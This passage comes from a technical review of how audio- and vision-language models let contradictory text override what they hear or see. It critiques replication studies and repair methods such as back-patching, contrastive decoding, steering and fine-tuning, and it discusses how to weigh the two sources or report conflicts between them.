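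Cho and colleagues suggest that the patch amplifies the audio and draws more attention to it. In Qwen2-Audio, the vectors at the audio positions became about 46% longer, and the share of attention they received in the final step rose by about 0.10. The Ultravox results fit this explanation less well, because almost all of the average increase in attention came from conflicts over time expressions, while attention to the audio fell very slightly for adjectives and negations.

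### A replication without a gain

Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the English task and found that back-patching had almost no effect. Qwen2-Audio followed the recording in 20.7% of 300 conflicts before back-patching and 21.3% after, a gain of 0.007 on the scale above (95% confidence interval −0.027 to +0.040). The patch corrected 14 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong.

They compare this with the published gain of +0.16, but that is the average over eight languages. The right comparison is the English gain of +0.10, which is still well outside the interval.

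They used the published layers for each type of conflict. Because the original paper doesn't say whether it numbers layers from zero or one, they also tried shifting every layer by one, which made no difference. Their recordings differed from the original ones because they used another speech synthesiser. Their items were also harder to begin with. The model followed the recording in 8% of their negation conflicts, compared with about 28% in the original study. Their negation items only added a "not", whereas the original ones also removed it.

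Banerjee and colleagues conclude that back-patching is sensitive to its settings, and don't claim to have refuted the original result. That seems fair, since a single pair of layers also failed on English in the original study. But this sensitivity makes the method hard to use, because someone running a voice assistant doesn't know in advance whether the next contradiction will concern a number or an adjective.

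They also tried back-patching on emotion, where the margin started about 7.4 nats below zero. Copying from layer 16 worked best, closing 7% of the gap according to the paper's text and 12% according to its table. Copying from the last layers made the margin slightly worse. The method had also failed on spoken words, the task it was designed for, so they draw no conclusion about how emotion conflicts work.

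### Making the audio louder inside the model

Banerjee and colleagues tried a more direct approach, multiplying the audio states by constants from 1.5 to 5. At a factor of 5, text dominance did not change, but accuracy on items with a true claim fell from 1.000 to 0.100. They infer that strengthening the audio targets the wrong variable.

This inference is too strong, because multiplying a state may not make it more influential. Each layer rescales the vector to a standard size before processing it, so

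$$\mathrm{norm}(5h) \approx \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

If the researchers scaled the residual stream, as their description suggests, the next attention layer calculated nearly the same keys and values as before, and the scaling would mainly have made each later layer's contribution smaller relative to the state it was added to. Cho and colleagues' use of vector length to measure signal strength has the same problem. When the scaling factor was 5, the margin was also undefined, so it is unclear what the unchanged rate of text dominance means.

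A better test would increase the attention weights on the recording or scale up the value vectors that attention copies from it. The repair that did work in this study blocked attention to the claim, which weakened the text's influence rather than strengthening the recording's.

### Combining two runs

Gao and colleagues leave the model's internal states alone and correct its output scores. They run the model once with the text and once without it, then move the first set of scores part of the way towards the second:

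$$z = z_{\text{conflict}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{free}} - z_{\text{conflict}})$$

The fraction $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input:

$$\alpha = \min(1,\ \lambda R N)$$

$N$ is 1 if the two runs give different answers and 0 if they agree, so the rule changes the scores only when they disagree. $R$ measures how confident the text-free run is. It equals the lead of that run's best answer over the runner-up, divided by a constant and capped at 1. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

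For the recording's answer to overtake the text's, $\alpha$ has to exceed

$$\frac{|M_{\text{conflict}}|}{M_{\text{free}} + |M_{\text{conflict}}|}$$

In the alarm example, suppose the margin for "yes" is +1 without the description and −2 with it. The threshold for $\alpha$ is then 2/3. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the corrected margin is $-2 + 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, and the model still answers "no". If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the margin is $-2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 0.4$, and the answer becomes "yes".

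With the default $\lambda$ of 0.5, the rule can at most average the two runs, so it chooses the recording's answer only if that answer's lead in the text-free run is larger than the lead of the text's answer in the conflict run. But in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, tuning set $\lambda$ to 1 or more. This allows $\alpha$ to reach 1, where the rule gives the text-free answer.

The tuned rule produced these changes, in percentage points averaged over five models:

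| Task | Gain in accuracy with false text | Loss in accuracy with true text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 46.6 | 5.8 |
| Vocal sounds | 46.9 | 5.7 |
| Emotion | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Spoken sentences | 64.4 | −0.1 |
| Average | 41.7 | 4.3 |

The paper's own summary is more favourable, with a gain of 45.8 points and a loss of 2.1. Those figures match the average of only nine combinations, which leave out two of the models and the emotion task.

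In a comparison on two models, the rule gained 34.1 points, while prompting the models to prioritise the audio gained 6.7. Both reduced accuracy with true text by the same amount. The rule also beat earlier decoding methods that compare the normal run with one on silent or distorted audio. Those methods measure how much the model relies on sound, whereas removing the text shows the output the model would give without the contradiction.

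Much of the benefit comes from having the text-free answer, and less from how the rule blends the scores. A simpler rule takes the text-free answer whenever its lead is large enough. Gao and colleagues averaged the gains available at losses of up to 5 points and got 29.5 for the simpler rule and 33.3 for their own.

### Images, and the trouble with emotion

The rule also worked on images with its default settings. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of easy recognition questions, it raised accuracy on examples where the text conflicted with the image from 43.0% to 83.5% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 55.5% to 82.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy with consistent text fell by at most 0.5 percentage points.

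This is close to the ideal case, because the benchmark includes only items that models can answer from the image alone. The smaller model's two runs disagreed on 56.5% of the conflicts. Switching completely to the image-only answer whenever they disagreed could have scored up to 99.5%, so the default setting was too cautious here.

Emotion inputs have the opposite problem. The text-free run was reliable on 35.3% of them, compared with 88.3% of other inputs, and the rule can't recover an answer that neither run gives. We would expect this if some of the evidence about emotion was lost or unreadable.

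Training the language model should then help more. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on conflicts, which raised its accuracy on contradicted emotions to 40.5%, compared with 20.5% for the decoding rule, but lowered its accuracy on emotion by 21.7 points when the text was true. The original model already recognised 46.5% of emotions without the text, so the training may only have taught it to rely on what it could already use. In Ultravox, by contrast, fine-tuning on emotion let the model use evidence that it couldn't use before.

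Where the decoding rule works, the model must have been able to use the recording. This rules out the explanations that the model never encoded the evidence or could not read it. Like other forms of text deletion, though, the rule can't show whether the text had overwritten, outweighed or counteracted the evidence.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal states while it runs. To derive a vector for Qwen2-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues told the model to rely on the image, then told it to rely on the text, and averaged the difference in its states at the last position over many examples. They scaled this vector and added it at every position in a selected layer. The model then followed the image in 48.1% of conflicts, up from 15.3%. When told to rely on the image but not steered, it did so in 32.3%.

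Guessing can't explain the result. The benchmark asks each question twice with the options swapped and counts only consistent answers, so a model that guessed would appear to follow the image about 25% of the time. Evidence from the image must have been available in many conflicts where the model had previously followed the text. But the vector changed the states at the image, text and answer positions at once, so its success doesn't show at which of these positions the text's influence had outweighed the image's.

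In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) measured how much attention each of Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 heads gave to the recording from the answer position. They selected the 20 heads whose attention best predicted whether the model would answer correctly. In the layers containing those heads, they subtracted the model's states for silence from its states for the recording. Adding a multiple of this difference to the final state raised accuracy on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, sounds and music, from 49.20% to 57.25%. Using the layers of randomly chosen heads instead raised accuracy by about 2 points.

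This experiment suggests that Qwen2-Audio gives sound too little weight even on ordinary questions. It doesn't test whether a false claim suppresses audio information, because MMAU contains no contradictory text. The method only amplifies a difference that the recording has already made to the model's states, so it can't supply evidence that those states lack.

### Training on contradictions

Billa fine-tuned either Ultravox's projector or its language model on conflicts over numbers and adjectives, mixed with an equal number of matching pairs. The table shows results on 29,263 items with other kinds of change.

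| Part trained | Followed false transcript | Correct from recording alone | Correct with matching transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Projector | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Text dominance rose by 26.5 percentage points after training the projector, a relative increase of 54%, and fell by 23.9 percentage points after training the language model, a relative decrease of 48%. The paper reports the percentage-point changes as percentages.

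Billa takes the contrast as evidence that the language model, more than the audio path, determines which source the answer follows. The projector result supports this only weakly, because after that training the model answered barely better than chance from the recording alone, so little audio information was competing with the transcript. The training seems to have damaged the audio path, and the paper suggests it may have done so by producing vectors that the unchanged language model could not use. A better-trained projector might have had a different effect.

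The language model result is also odd, because after training the model followed the recording in 74.5% of conflicts but was right only 56.3% of the time from the recording alone. It may have learned a shortcut. In the prompts printed in the paper, the conflict version includes a warning that the transcript may be incorrect, and the matching version doesn't. If the training used the same prompts, the model could have learned to pick the option that contradicts the transcript whenever the warning appears. It would then score well on both conflicting and matching pairs without using the recording.

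Text dominance fell to 10% or less in English, German and Italian but stayed at 49 to 54% in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. This counts against a pure shortcut, because a rule that needs only the text might be expected to carry over more evenly across languages. The model could also have scored poorly on recordings alone simply because the training included no examples in that format. Giving the model the warning with a *correct* transcript would settle whether it uses the shortcut, because if it does, it would then choose the wrong option.

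### Which source should win

Most of these studies count a model as improved when it follows the recording or image more often, but that is an improvement only if the recording or image is right.

Cho and colleagues compare their models with an even split between the two sources, but describe it as a diagnostic reference and not a goal for deployed systems. A model could reach an even split by choosing a source at random. In their example prompt, they also ask for an answer based on the inputs provided without saying which one to trust, so a model that follows the transcript breaks no instruction and makes no clear mistake.

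A fixed preference for the recording helps only if the text is false often enough. If a repair gains $G$ points when the text is false and loses $L$ points when it is true, it raises overall accuracy when the share of inputs with false text is greater than

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Given its average gain and loss, the decoding rule is worth using if more than about 9% of the descriptions are false. For questions about emotion that Qwen2-Audio answered in its own words, the rule gained 19.5 points with false text and lost 55 with true text, so it would be worth using there only if more than about 74% of the descriptions were false.

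Text can also deserve more weight than the other source. When Zhang and colleagues steered a model towards text in a translation task with accompanying pictures, the standard score for English to Turkish rose from 8.92 to 10.22. They suggest that the pictures had led the model to add unnecessary details. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unclear audio with a reliable transcript, which is the important case for recordings. Their attention block weakens a claim whether it is true or false.

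Following the user's instruction is a better policy when the user knows which source is reliable. Models can partly follow such instructions, and the "router" heads described earlier are one mechanism for doing so. In Billa's prompt tests, calling the transcript corrupted helped more than telling the model to ignore it, but this only helps users who know the transcript is wrong.

Without that knowledge, a model should weigh each source by how likely it is to be right. Gemini answered 97.2% of ALME questions correctly from the recording alone. Suppose the transcripts in some application are right 90% of the time, that errors in the two sources are independent, and that there are two possible answers. When the sources disagree, the recording is right with probability

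$$\frac{0.972 \times 0.10}{0.972 \times 0.10 + 0.028 \times 0.90} \approx 0.79$$

If the transcripts are right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.26, and the model should usually follow the transcript. The best choice changes even though the model and the recording stay the same.

Models already respond to some signs of a source's quality, though not always sensibly. Zhang and colleagues found that noise in an image shifted models towards the text, and spelling or grammar mistakes in the text shifted them towards the image. The models could still interpret the degraded source almost as well as before, so the shift reflected the source's appearance more than its reliability. This tendency would favour a fluent false description. Gao and colleagues' decoding rule checks the model's confidence in the recording but has no equivalent check on the text.

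### Reporting the conflict

A model could also tell the user that the sources disagree. For the alarm, it might reply that the sound is intermittent according to the description but sounds continuous in the recording. The user could then check, which is safer when the stakes are high than having the model pick one source without saying so. The model would need a way to detect conflicts.

Disagreement between Gao and colleagues' two runs is a promising signal that the text has reversed the model's preference. Combined with the confidence check, it identified 98.2% of these reversals, and 87.9% of the cases it flagged were real reversals. These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the researchers defined a reversal by comparing the same two runs.

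The image test is more useful because it includes inputs without a contradiction. For the smaller model, the signal appeared on 56.5% of contradictory inputs and 0.5% of consistent ones. For the larger model, it appeared on 42.5% and 2.0%. If 5% of inputs contained a contradiction, about 86% of the smaller model's warnings would be correct, but only about 53% of the larger model's.

In most of the missed conflicts, the model probably already followed the image, so removing the text doesn't change its answer. A third run on the text alone would catch many of these, because the system could compare the text-only answer with the image-only answer. If a model answers correctly from each source alone at least 95% of the time, this comparison would detect at least 90% of contradictions on two-option questions. The probes described earlier, which detect whether two sources agree, might provide a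 similar warning without extra runs.

Comparing answers works poorly when the model can't interpret one of the sources. Since the five audio models recognised only about half of the emotions without text, comparing their answers with the descriptions would give a false warning about half the time even if every description were true.
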